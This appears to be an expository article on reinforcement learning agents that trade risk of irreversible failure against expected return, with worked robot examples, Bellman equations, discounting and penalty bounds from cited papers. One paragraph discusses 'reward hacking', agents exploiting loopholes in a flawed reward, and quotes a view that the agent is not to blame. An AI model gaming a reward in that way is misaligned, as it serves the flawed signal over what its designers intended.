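# Risky shortcuts and safe detours: how reinforcement learning trades catastrophic failure against expected return

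## Reward, policies and failures that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent may drive a car, move a robot arm or play a game. Training shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects the most reward on average. This is usually what the designer wants, but it is a problem when the quickest way to do a job carries some chance of wrecking the machine.

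A robot that has to get past a field of loose rock can cross it, which is fast but may tip the robot over for good, or go round, which is slow and safe. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated driving task with a similar choice. The short route runs through three hazard cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, roughly what three cells with a one-in-ten chance each would produce. It still yields more reward on average than the detour, so an agent that maximises average reward takes it. Whether such an agent takes the risky route in general depends on the chance of a crash, the time saved, the penalty the designer sets for a crash, and whether the agent has a decent estimate of the crash probability.

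### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show all its parts in a small example.

A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns, starting at the top left. A wall fills one cell in the middle row. Each cell the robot can occupy is a *state*, and the four moves (up, down, left, right) are its *actions*. After each move, the robot receives a number called the *reward*. The bottom-right cell gives +1 and the cell directly above it gives −1, and entering either one ends the run. Entering any other cell gives −0.04. The robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and veers off at a right angle with probability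 0.1 to either side, staying put if it hits a wall. These are the *transition probabilities*.

The process is "Markov" because the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The designer has to describe the state fully enough for this to be true. If a cracked wheel makes the next crossing more dangerous, for example, the state has to include the crack.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A fixed list of moves won't do, as Gao points out, because one slip can put the robot somewhere the list never planned for. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it:

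G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it comes ten steps later.

A shortcut increases an agent's return only if the return depends on time. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement in training. A robot that wanders for an hour before escaping gets the same return as one that walks straight out. Adding a cost per step or a discount factor below 1 fixes this, but either one also gives the robot an incentive to cut across dangerous ground.

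Because chance affects the return, the agent tries to maximise the *expected return*, the average over all possible outcomes. An agent that judges policies by this average alone is *risk-neutral*. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is a strong form of the underlying assumption: all that we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It is not obvious that this covers a wish not to destroy the robot.

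### Values and the Bellman equation

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from there. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. An agent that has the Q-values needs nothing else in order to act: in each state it picks the action with the largest one. The Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

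Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. The sum Σ runs over every pair of next state and reward. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted Q-value of the best next action a′, so an action's value is the expected total of the two. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution.

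The recursion works because rewards add up over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, treats this additivity as the main structural assumption behind the "principle of optimality". Under this principle, the tail of an optimal policy must itself be optimal for the problem that remains. An objective such as "make the worst tenth of runs as good as possible" is harder to split into time steps in this way.

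Gao works one case by hand, and it happens to be a choice between a shortcut and a detour. The robot stands in the top row, third column. Going down takes it past the −1 cell and reaches the goal in three moves if nothing slips. Going left takes it round the wall in seven. Gao sets γ to 1 and counts the reward for entering a cell as part of that cell's value, so each Q-value is just a weighted average of neighbouring values:

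- Down: 0.8 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.388 + 0.1 × 0.655 = 0.632
- Left: 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.611 = 0.651

Moving left is the best choice by a small margin when the penalty per step is 0.04. If the penalty is instead between 0.085 and about 0.43, the best move from the same cell is down, past the −1, even though the danger is the same.

### Learning Q-values from experience

Gao's robot had the transition probabilities in advance. A learning agent usually does not, and has to work from the transitions it actually experiences. *Q-learning*, one of the methods that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, starts with arbitrary guesses for the Q-values and corrects one of them after every step:

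Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the estimate of the action's value from the latest step and the current guess. The learning rate η (eta) sets the fraction of that gap to close. With η = 0.1, a current guess of 0.60 and an estimate of 0.80, the new guess is 0.62. To keep exploring, the agent occasionally takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest current guess. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the guesses, and the method is called *deep Q-learning*.

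This procedure treats a crash as one more sample. If the guess for crossing is 0.60 and the robot crashes with a reward of −1, the new guess is 0.44, and a few good crossings will raise it again. Before the first crash, the robot has no such sample. Sutton and Barto count it as an advantage of learning from experience that the agent puts more effort into states it meets often and less into rare ones. It does little harm if a backgammon program plays badly in positions that never come up against experts, but this is much harder to say of a robot that handles a rare but fatal patch of ground badly.

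### The failure state

A *failure state* is a state that the agent cannot leave and from which it can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot stuck at the bottom of a shaft is in a failure state. Planning researchers call this a dead end. In an MDP, a failure state is *absorbing*, which means that every action leads back to the same state with probability 1.

Sutton and Barto use absorbing states to describe finite episodes and endless tasks in one notation. They treat the end of any episode as entry into a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward forever, so its value is zero. This puts the robot that reached its goal and the robot that fell down the shaft in the same mathematical position. The only difference between them in the model is the rewards they collected up to and including the moment of entry.

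When the penalty for each step in Gao's grid exceeds about 1.63, the robot generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is the −1 cell, because ending the run stops the penalties.

Discounting has also long been linked to the risk of destruction. Gao notes that γ = 0.9 could represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, state this link exactly for an underwater robot that faces the same probability δ of destruction at every step, whatever it does. If destruction means moving to an absorbing state of value zero, a risk-neutral agent can ignore it and use the discount factor 1 − δ instead. This requires the risk to be constant, because a single discount factor cannot represent rock that is more dangerous than the path around it.

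### Three things that go by the name of cost

Researchers use the word "cost", and often "failure" too, for events with very different consequences.

A *passing cost* is a penalty after which the agent carries on. The 0.04 penalty per step is one example. A less obvious one is the flat battery in Sutton and Barto's recycling robot, which collects empty cans in an office. If the battery runs down during a search, the robot receives a reward of −3, someone rescues and recharges it, and it resumes work at full charge.

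When an episode ends in a reset, the agent loses whatever reward it could still have earned in that episode. In the pole-balancing task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and after each fall the pole goes back to vertical. Sutton and Barto write that the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended". Resetting a simulator is free, but if a physical robot falls down a shaft, a reset means buying another robot, and the episode's return need not include that cost.

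Permanent loss of the agent ends all future reward, because no new episode follows. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated tasks with adjustable reversibility, separates recoverable states from absorbing ones, which the agent cannot leave, and compares agents with and without resets. If the chance of falling into an absorbing state is ε at each step, the chance of surviving t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.001, an agent that is reset every 100 steps fails in about 9.5% of its episodes and starts again after each one. An agent that is never reset has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

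Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that agents without resets inevitably end up trapped wherever they cannot avoid such hazards completely. This is true if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive level. But an agent has a chance of surviving forever if, and only if, it learns to reduce the risk so quickly that the risks over all future steps add up to a finite total, and no single step is certain to be fatal.

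### Known chances and unknown ones

A roulette player faces risk but knows the odds, and more data would not make the wheel any less random. Someone crossing a frozen lake for the first time faces risk without knowing the odds. This added uncertainty about the true probabilities, called *epistemic uncertainty*, comes from having too little data, so more observations reduce it.

The Bellman equation takes p as given, so an agent that plugs in an estimate treats it as the truth. In the driving task of Löhr and colleagues, the simplest agent estimates each hazard cell's crash probability from the crashes in its records. If the records contain no crashes, the estimate is zero, and the short route looks perfectly safe as well as faster. This happens easily, since five visits to a cell with a true crash probability of 10% produce no crash 59% of the time. Löhr and colleagues also tested an agent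 that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It too drove into the hazard while crashes were missing from the data, because the extra weight has no effect when the estimated probability of a crash is zero. Their own method keeps a range of probabilities compatible with the records, which is wider for cells with fewer visits. The agent using this method took the detour throughout.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

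A method can make training safe without making the finished policy safe, or the reverse. Patel and Ruszczyński aim for a safe finished policy. All the learning happens on a computer, so training puts no real robot at risk. Their training runs never simulate the robot's destruction, but they test the finished policies in simulations that include it.

Shaik and Venkataraman tested MoReFree, a method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, on a task where an inward force traps any agent that enters a region too slowly. While exploring, the agent fell into the trap as the hazard grew, but its finished policy crossed the region at speed and never got stuck. Although this is a complete success in a simulator, training with a single physical robot might well have ended before the agent learned that policy.

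In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that, in settings without a simulator or resets, finding a good policy is futile if the agent does irreparable damage on the way. They observe that nearly all of learning theory relies on the assumption, explicit or implicit, that an agent can recover from any error, which allows an algorithm to try everything. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem drops this assumption. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here, because the agent can only find out by taking one of the actions, and it cannot undo that choice. The information has to come from outside, so they propose giving the agent a mentor it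 can ask before it acts.

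## Why maximising expected return can favour the risky route

An agent can know every probability exactly and still choose the dangerous route. Suppose a robot has to reach a base on the far side of a rocky slope. The shortcut takes 10 steps, and the robot has a 5% chance of tipping over and wrecking itself on the last one. The detour takes 30 steps and is safe. The robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 100 for reaching the base, and loses 50 if it crashes. There is no discounting.

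| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 30 |
| Crash probability | 5% | 0% |
| Return if the robot arrives | 90 | 70 |
| Return if it crashes | −60 | – |
| Expected return | 82.5 | 70 |

The shortcut's expected return is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−60) = 82.5, which is 12.5 more than the detour's, so a risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut. Such an agent considers only the average, although each trip by the shortcut earns either 90 or −60. The shortcut saves 20 points of time on every trip. A crash leaves the robot 150 points worse off than an arrival by the same route, but crashes happen on only one trip in twenty, so they reduce the average return by 7.5 points.

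### Where the choice flips

The agent's preference changes at the indifference point, where both routes are worth the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use such points to test the reward functions that researchers write for self-driving cars. They take a bad outcome A, a middling outcome B and a good outcome C, and look for the probability q at which a gamble between C and A is worth exactly as much as having B for certain:

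G(B) = q · G(C) + (1 − q) · G(A)

Here B is the detour, C is a successful shortcut and A is a crash. The equation becomes 70 = 90q − 60(1 − q), which gives q = 86.7%. The robot is indifferent between the routes when the shortcut's crash probability is 13.3%, and it takes the shortcut when the probability is lower.

The same equation gives the penalty at which the two routes are worth the same. If the crash probability stays at 5% and the penalty is L, the shortcut is worth 85 − 0.05L, which equals 70 when L = 300. The designer would therefore have to raise the penalty to more than six times its present value before the robot changed its route. Choosing a suitable penalty for a real machine is much harder than in this example.

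In general, the highest crash probability that the agent accepts is

p* = (cost per step × steps saved) / (goal reward + failure penalty)

With the numbers above this is 20/150. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every reward and penalty changes nothing.

The crash probability can change which route maximises expected return, even if the rewards stay the same. Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro (2021), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each step gives a reward of -1 and falling off gives -20 and ends the run. With some probability, the agent makes a random downward move instead of the one it chose. The best path stays a row away from the cliff when that probability is 0.1, leaving room to recover from a slip, but runs along the edge when it is 0.01. Rezaee and colleagues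 take this as a reason not to maximise average reward at all, since for a real car, the designer has many rewards to set and doesn't know the probabilities in advance.

### One robot, many missions

The calculation so far covers only one trip. If the same robot has more missions to run and nobody can replace it, a crash also loses all the reward it would have earned on them. An agent trained where resets carry no penalty counts a crash as a loss of 150 points, whether the real robot has one mission left or a hundred.

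Suppose the robot has N missions to run and a crash ends all the later ones. If it always takes the detour, it earns 70N. If it always takes the shortcut, it starts each mission only if it has survived all the earlier ones, so its expected total is

82.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᴺ⁻¹) = 1650 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ)

Over seven missions, the shortcut still has the higher expected return, with about 498 points against the detour's 490. Over eight, the detour leads by 560 to about 555, and the gap then widens quickly. The shortcut's expected total never exceeds 1650, however many missions there are, because a robot that always takes it lasts 20 missions on average. Over 100 missions, that robot earns about 1640 points on average, while one that always takes the detour earns 7000.

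The robot doesn't have to do the same thing every time, though, and the way to find its best policy is to work backwards from the last mission. Let V(n) be the highest expected total with n missions left, starting from V(0) = 0. On each mission the robot can take the shortcut, which earns 82.5 on average and keeps the rest with probability 0.95, or the detour, which earns 70 and keeps the rest for certain:

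V(n) = max[ 82.5 + 0.95 · V(n − 1), 70 + V(n − 1) ]

This is the Bellman equation with the number of missions left as the state.

| Missions left | Value of later missions | Shortcut now | Detour now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 82.5 | 160.9 | 152.5 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 160.9 | 235.3 | 230.9 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 235.3 | 306.1 | 305.3 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 306.1 | 373.3 | 376.1 | Detour |
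| 6 | 376.1 | 439.8 | 446.1 | Detour |

On the last mission, the robot has no later missions to lose, so the single-trip answer holds. The earlier the mission, the more the robot has to lose. The shortcut gains 12.5 points now but loses an average of 5% of the later missions' value, so it is the better choice only while that value is below 250. With four missions left, the later ones are worth 235 and the shortcut wins by less than a point. With five left, the later ones are worth 306, so the robot should take the detour on that mission and all earlier ones. Adding the designer's 50-point crash penalty to the threshold of 250 in lost missions gives the earlier penalty of 300.

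Over eight missions this policy earns about 586, more than either fixed rule. Always taking the shortcut risks losing the robot when seven later missions still depend on it, and always taking the detour is needlessly careful at the end. The agent can follow the better policy only if the designer includes the number of remaining missions in the state, because otherwise it can't tell the first mission from the last.

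The calculation changes again if the owner can buy a new robot. Taking the shortcut every time gains 12.5 points per mission and destroys one robot in every 20 missions, so the shortcut is the better choice as long as a replacement costs less than 250 points on top of the penalty. This is always true when resets are free, because a replacement then costs nothing.

Agents do respond to this penalty in experiments. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to run forward as fast as possible. A robot that flipped over or was about to fall went back to a starting position with a penalty of 10, then continued collecting reward. In the usual episodic version of such a task, a fall ends the run, so the robot collects no further reward. They ran the same algorithms on both versions and compared the resulting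 policies on the continuing one. The agents trained on the continuing version collected more reward and fell more often. Raising the reset penalty made falls rarer and, in some cases, also increased total reward.

So a reset can make an agent either too bold or too careful, depending on what the training problem counts after a failure. A walking robot in an episodic task avoids falls partly because each one cuts off reward that a real robot could go on earning after someone picked it up. The robot on the slope can be too bold. If it crashes, it loses the 100 points for reaching the base and takes a penalty of 50, but the return leaves out all the later missions it would miss.

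Researchers have tended to avoid tasks where losses are permanent. For their experiments without resets, Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which the robot can recover from nearly any position, and they widened a four-legged robot's joint range so that it could right itself after flipping over. Shaik and Venkataraman find that earlier work on training without resets also tends to avoid permanent losses, and some of it analyses only problems without irreversible states.

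### The price of a step

In the formula for p*, the penalty per step multiplies the whole numerator. If the penalty for each step on the slope were 0.375 points instead of 1, the 20 steps saved would be worth 7.5 points, equal to the average loss from the crash. With any smaller penalty, the robot would take the detour.

The best-known demonstration of this is the three-by-four grid from Gao's lecture notes, with a +1 exit, a −1 exit and a one-in-five chance of slipping sideways. It comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, where it appears the other way up. The chapter keeps the exits and the chance of slipping fixed and varies only the reward for each step.

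| Reward per step | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits and collects reward forever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Takes no risk of entering the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Prefers the long way round but accepts a little risk |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts some risk of −1 |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |

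Six other policies are optimal in other ranges, by the chapter's count.

The smallest of these thresholds follows from a short calculation. In Gao's layout, suppose the robot has slipped into the top right corner, directly above the −1 exit. If it tries to move left, it gets away with probability 0.8, slips down into the −1 exit with probability 0.1, and slips up against the wall and stays put with probability 0.1. If it keeps trying until it leaves the corner, it takes 1.1 steps on average and ends in the −1 exit one time in nine.

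The robot can also push upwards against the wall, which looks absurd but is perfectly safe. The only slip that moves it is the one to the left, with probability 0.1, so it needs ten pushes on average. If a step costs c and the cell to the left is worth V, the two options are worth:

- Push against the wall: V − 10c
- Move left: (8/9) · V − 1/9 − (10/9) · c

They are equal when V + 1 = 80c. A robot that avoids all risk averages about 10.3 steps from the cell on the left to the +1 exit, so V is about 1 − 10.3c. Substituting gives 2 = 90.3c, or c = 0.0221.

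A larger penalty per step makes the agent take more risks because the safe options on this grid take more steps. In the corner, the safe option takes about nine extra steps, while the quick one carries a one-in-nine chance of losing about 2 points. Raising the step penalty increases the total penalty for those nine steps but barely changes the expected loss from the quick option. Gao notes that the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve.

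With a penalty of 0.04 per move, the robot has already stopped pushing against walls. Hahsler's *MDP* solves the same grid in code and lists the value of every action. In the cell beside the −1 exit, heading straight for the goal is worth 0.700 and pushing against the inner wall is worth 0.681, so the robot heads for the goal and accepts a 10% chance of slipping into that exit. One cell earlier, where the longer route is still available, the robot takes it.

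The robot on the slope would also head for the nearest exit if the penalty per step were more than about 15.8 points. Wrecking itself on its first step, if it could, would then give a higher expected return than taking nine more steps for a very probable 100 points.

A deadline can have the same effect as a penalty for each step. *Making Complex Decisions* describes a robot that starts in the cell where the shortcut begins and has only three moves. It must head straight for the goal, past the −1, to have any chance of reaching it, whereas with 100 moves it has time to take the safe route. On the slope, a robot limited to 20 steps would lose 20 points on the detour and never arrive. If the detour and the shortcut were its only options, it would take the shortcut at any crash probability below 73%.

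### Destruction as a discount factor

The crash on the slope happens at one place, but some dangers, such as a leak or a storm, are present all the time. A risk-neutral agent can represent such a danger with a discount factor, as with Patel and Ruszczyński's underwater robot.

Suppose that after every step there is the same probability δ that something destroys the robot, wherever it is and whatever it does, and that a destroyed robot earns nothing more. It collects the first reward R₁ for certain. It collects R₂ only if it survives once, with probability 1 − δ, and R₃ only if it survives twice. Its expected total is the average of

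R₁ + (1 − δ)R₂ + (1 − δ)²R₃ + …

This is the discounted return of an indestructible robot whose discount factor is γ = 1 − δ. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the equality holds for every policy, state and action, so all policies rank in the same order for both robots. Conversely, any discount factor amounts to an assumption about how long the agent will last. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) gives the average lifetime as 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

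The two robots match only in their average return. The robot in danger gets either all of a later reward or none of it, while the discounting robot always gets a fixed fraction of it. The two cases are therefore not equivalent for a risk-averse agent, which also cares how bad the bad outcomes are.

If each step on the slope carries a 1% chance of destruction, on top of the crash at the end of the shortcut, the values are as follows. A robot that faces no per-step danger but discounts with γ = 0.99 has the same values.

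| | No background danger | 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 82.5 | 74.9 |
| Detour | 70 | 48.7 |
| Highest crash probability accepted | 13.3% | 24.2% |

The robot now accepts almost twice the crash probability, and it is right to hurry if the background danger is real, because the detour exposes it to that danger for 20 more steps. Its chance of arriving is about 75% by the detour and 87% by the shortcut, even with the risk of a crash included. The shortcut is safer whenever the background danger exceeds about 0.26% per step. Above that level, a higher penalty for destruction of any kind would push the robot *towards* the shortcut, because it is less likely to be destroyed there.

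Discounting causes problems when the background danger it implies is not real. Designers often discount for technical reasons, since a discount factor below 1 guarantees that standard algorithms converge. In their review of self-driving research, Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the papers discounted future reward to help the learning algorithm, although the usual view is that tasks with a natural end should go undiscounted. Hansen warns that discounting can change which policy is best, and may even rank a policy that circles forever above one that reaches the goal. On the slope, a robot with γ = 0.99 and no background danger has a 100% chance of arriving by the detour and 95% by the shortcut. But it chooses as if it would survive only 100 steps on average, so it accepts the shortcut's 5% risk of not arriving to avoid a danger that does not exist.

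Discounting also shrinks penalties for failures that lie far ahead. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Suppose a robot can save five steps now by straining an axle, which will certainly snap 500 steps later at a penalty of 300. After discounting, the penalty is about 2 points and the saved steps are worth nearly 5, so the agent strains the axle unless the break would also forfeit a lot of later reward. This choice makes sense if the robot has less than a 1% chance of still operating when the axle snaps, but it is a bad mistake if the robot will certainly still be operating. Raising the penalty to 600 wouldn't prevent it.

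### When the rate of destruction is unknown

The equivalence also requires the agent to know the rate of destruction. Fedus and colleagues, building on a 1998 result by Sozou, work out what happens when it doesn't. If λ is the rate of destruction, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). Suppose that λ differs from one environment to the next, with small values more common than large ones (an exponential distribution with mean k). Averaging the survival chance over all the possible rates gives

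1 / (1 + kt)

This is *hyperbolic* discounting, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With a known rate of 0.05, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 20 steps, compared with 50% for an unknown rate that averages 0.05. The chance is higher with the unknown rate because some of the possible environments are nearly harmless, and most long survivals happen in those.

An agent that is uncertain about its death rate has less reason to hurry. In Pathworld, a test environment from Fedus and colleagues, an agent picks one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths offer more reward but carry more risk. If the agent knows that the death rate is 0.05 per step, the best choice is path 3, with an expected value of about 1.91, followed by path 4 at 1.80. If it knows only that the rate averages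 0.05, paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22. An agent that combined many discount factors into a hyperbolic one estimated the true values almost exactly, which agents with a single discount factor failed to do. One with γ = 0.975 picked the right path but misjudged the value of the others, so it could choose badly if that path were closed.

### Optimal choice or faulty learning

On the slope as first described, the shortcut is the right answer to the problem the designer wrote down. It is also the right choice in practice if the 50-point penalty reflects the full loss from wrecking the robot and the robot has no other work to do. If the robot is worth more than that, the reward is wrong, and a better learning algorithm would only find the shortcut sooner.

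Published reward functions contain mistakes of this kind. Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in ten papers on self-driving cars, nine of which gave enough detail to calculate returns. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would have the same return. Even under the stricter of the two, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. They note that one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

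Researchers often call it "reward hacking" when agents exploit loopholes in a reward. Knox and colleagues object that such terms "unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". The same objection applies to a robot that takes a risky shortcut.

A learning error is different, and it can look like good judgement. Suppose a robot estimates the value of the shortcut by averaging the returns from its own trips, and crashes once in its first five. Its average is (4 × 90 − 60)/5 = 60, which is below the 70 it gets from the detour, so it switches to the detour and stays there. Its estimate for the shortcut is too low. With more trips on that route, the average would approach 82.5, and the robot would go back to the shortcut.

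## How large a penalty for failure has to be

The robot on the slope switches to the detour once the failure penalty passes 300 points. In most tasks where an agent can stay safe, a large enough penalty will make it do so. How large is hard to determine, because it depends on details of the task that the designer often doesn't know, and no single penalty works for every task.

### When the agent can stay safe

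*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest guarantee, for an agent whose actions have no random effects. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which such an agent can avoid failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a cliff is outside the kernel, even though it hasn't hit the ground yet.

Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy safe, provided the agent starts inside the kernel. These policies also earn the highest return of any safe policy under the original reward. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does.

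The idea of the proof is to compare leaving the kernel with staying in it. Let R be the highest reward per step outside the kernel. An agent that leaves can collect R for a while, but within T steps it has to pay the penalty p, which discounting has shrunk by a factor of at most γᵀ. An agent that stays never pays p, so the worst it can do under the best safe policy is some value V_min that doesn't depend on p at all. Raising p therefore makes leaving worse and changes nothing about staying. Apart from a correction for the reward on the step where the agent leaves, leaving is worse everywhere once

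p > [ R · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) − V_min ] / γᵀ

This also explains why, in theory, too large a penalty does no harm. The optimal agent never pays it.

Dividing by γᵀ can make the threshold very large. In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 point per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. Without discounting, a robot at the near edge would score −5 for crossing and 1 − p for a fall that lasts one unit, so any penalty p above 6 would keep it on the shelf. If the fall lasted ten units, the penalty would have to exceed 15.

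If the robot discounts rewards so that one received a unit of time later counts for 37% as much, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit, 295 for five, and 44,000 for ten. The threshold rises because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives at the end of a long fall, as it did with the strained axle. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. On the shelf, this means putting the penalty at the edge rather than on the ground.

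The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. The second example is a satellite that has to hold a certain height and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns 1 point for sitting at the target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that is bound to crash has nothing to gain. Designers often add rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, and these can raise the penalty needed. When the satellite earns the point for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it can collect points as it passes the target on its way to failure. When it loses points for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because staying safe means losing points in some states.

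Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar bound that is easier to calculate. They picture a car approaching a pedestrian. Beyond a certain point the car can't stop in time, but the collision follows within the time it takes to brake to a halt. If H is the longest such delay in steps, and the agent pays C on every step after a failure, it never chooses an unsafe action when

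C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. An agent that can no longer avoid failure gets at most r_max per step for H steps and then −C per step forever, while a safe agent gets at least r_min per step forever. Comparing these two returns gives the bound.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a delay of H = 10 steps, the per-step penalty C must exceed 0.106, a discounted total of about 10.6 over an infinite future. With H = 500, C must exceed 151. The bound of Massiani and colleagues also grows exponentially with the delay, but it requires the value of the worst safe state, which a designer rarely knows. The bound of Thomas and colleagues requires only the range of rewards and a guess at H. Their algorithm updates C from the rewards observed so far. On simulated running robots, it achieved rewards comparable to those of several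 other safe-learning methods, with far fewer safety violations.

### When crashes happen by chance

Neither proof applies to the slope, where a robot that takes the shortcut usually survives. Rearranging the formula for p* shows that the robot switches routes at a penalty of 20/q − 100, where q is the probability of crashing on the shortcut.

| Crash probability on the shortcut | Penalty at which the robot switches |
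|---|---|
| 5% | 300 |
| 1% | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 19,900 |

The less likely a crash is, the larger the penalty must be to make the robot avoid the risk. Accepting a very small risk to save 20 steps may well be sensible. But to set the penalty for a robot that should take no avoidable risk, a designer has to know the smallest crash probability the robot will face.

Suppose the detour also has a 1% chance of a crash on its last step. The robot now switches to the detour at a penalty of 400, because the penalty affects the choice only through the difference in crash probability between the two routes, which has dropped from 5 percentage points to 4. If the detour's crash probability were 4%, the switch would happen at 1,900. No penalty can eliminate the risk of a crash here, since it can only move the robot to the less dangerous route.

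A very large penalty can also stop the robot from setting out at all. If waiting at the start gives a return of zero and the detour has a 1% crash probability, any penalty above 6,900 makes the robot stay there forever, because both routes then have a negative expected return. Massiani and colleagues suggest that their result should extend to random disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe whatever happens. Where it can't, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend setting a limit on the risk instead.

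Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy for this case as one that makes the probability of failure as small as possible. For undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in failure, they give a sufficient penalty of

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

D is the largest average number of steps that any policy takes to finish. C is roughly the smallest amount by which switching from one policy to another changes the chance of ending safely. If the agent's choices barely affect that chance, C is close to zero and the bound is huge.

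On the original slope, rewards per step range from −1 to 99, D is 30 and C is 0.05, so the bound is 60,000, about 200 times the penalty the robot needs. The bound is this large because it must cover every reward function within that range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this can't be true of each task separately, since a penalty of 301 is enough on the slope.

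Randomness can also come from the agent. Many popular algorithms add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour (an *entropy* bonus), partly because it helps the agent explore. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues show in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, although a large enough one brings it as close to completely safe as the designer likes.

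Suppose the robot on the slope chooses its route in this way with a temperature of 10. At a penalty of 700, the shortcut is worth 50 and the detour 70, yet the robot still takes the shortcut on about 12% of trips. The detour is its most likely choice at any penalty above 300. The same holds in general. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely actions are those of the safe policy, so the designer can train with the bonus and then use only the most likely action in each state. The bonus also helps with safety, because an agent next to a cliff has fewer safe actions to choose from and so can collect less of the bonus there. In the experiments, agents with a higher temperature kept further from the edge, which generally helped their policies cope with noise in their actions.

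### A finite price or an infinite one

Planning researchers have studied this problem using costs. In their standard model, the *stochastic shortest path* problem, each action adds a cost until the agent reaches the goal, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. An agent in a dead end never reaches the goal, so its total cost grows without limit. If every policy has some chance of ending there, all policies have infinite expected cost and can't be ranked by it.

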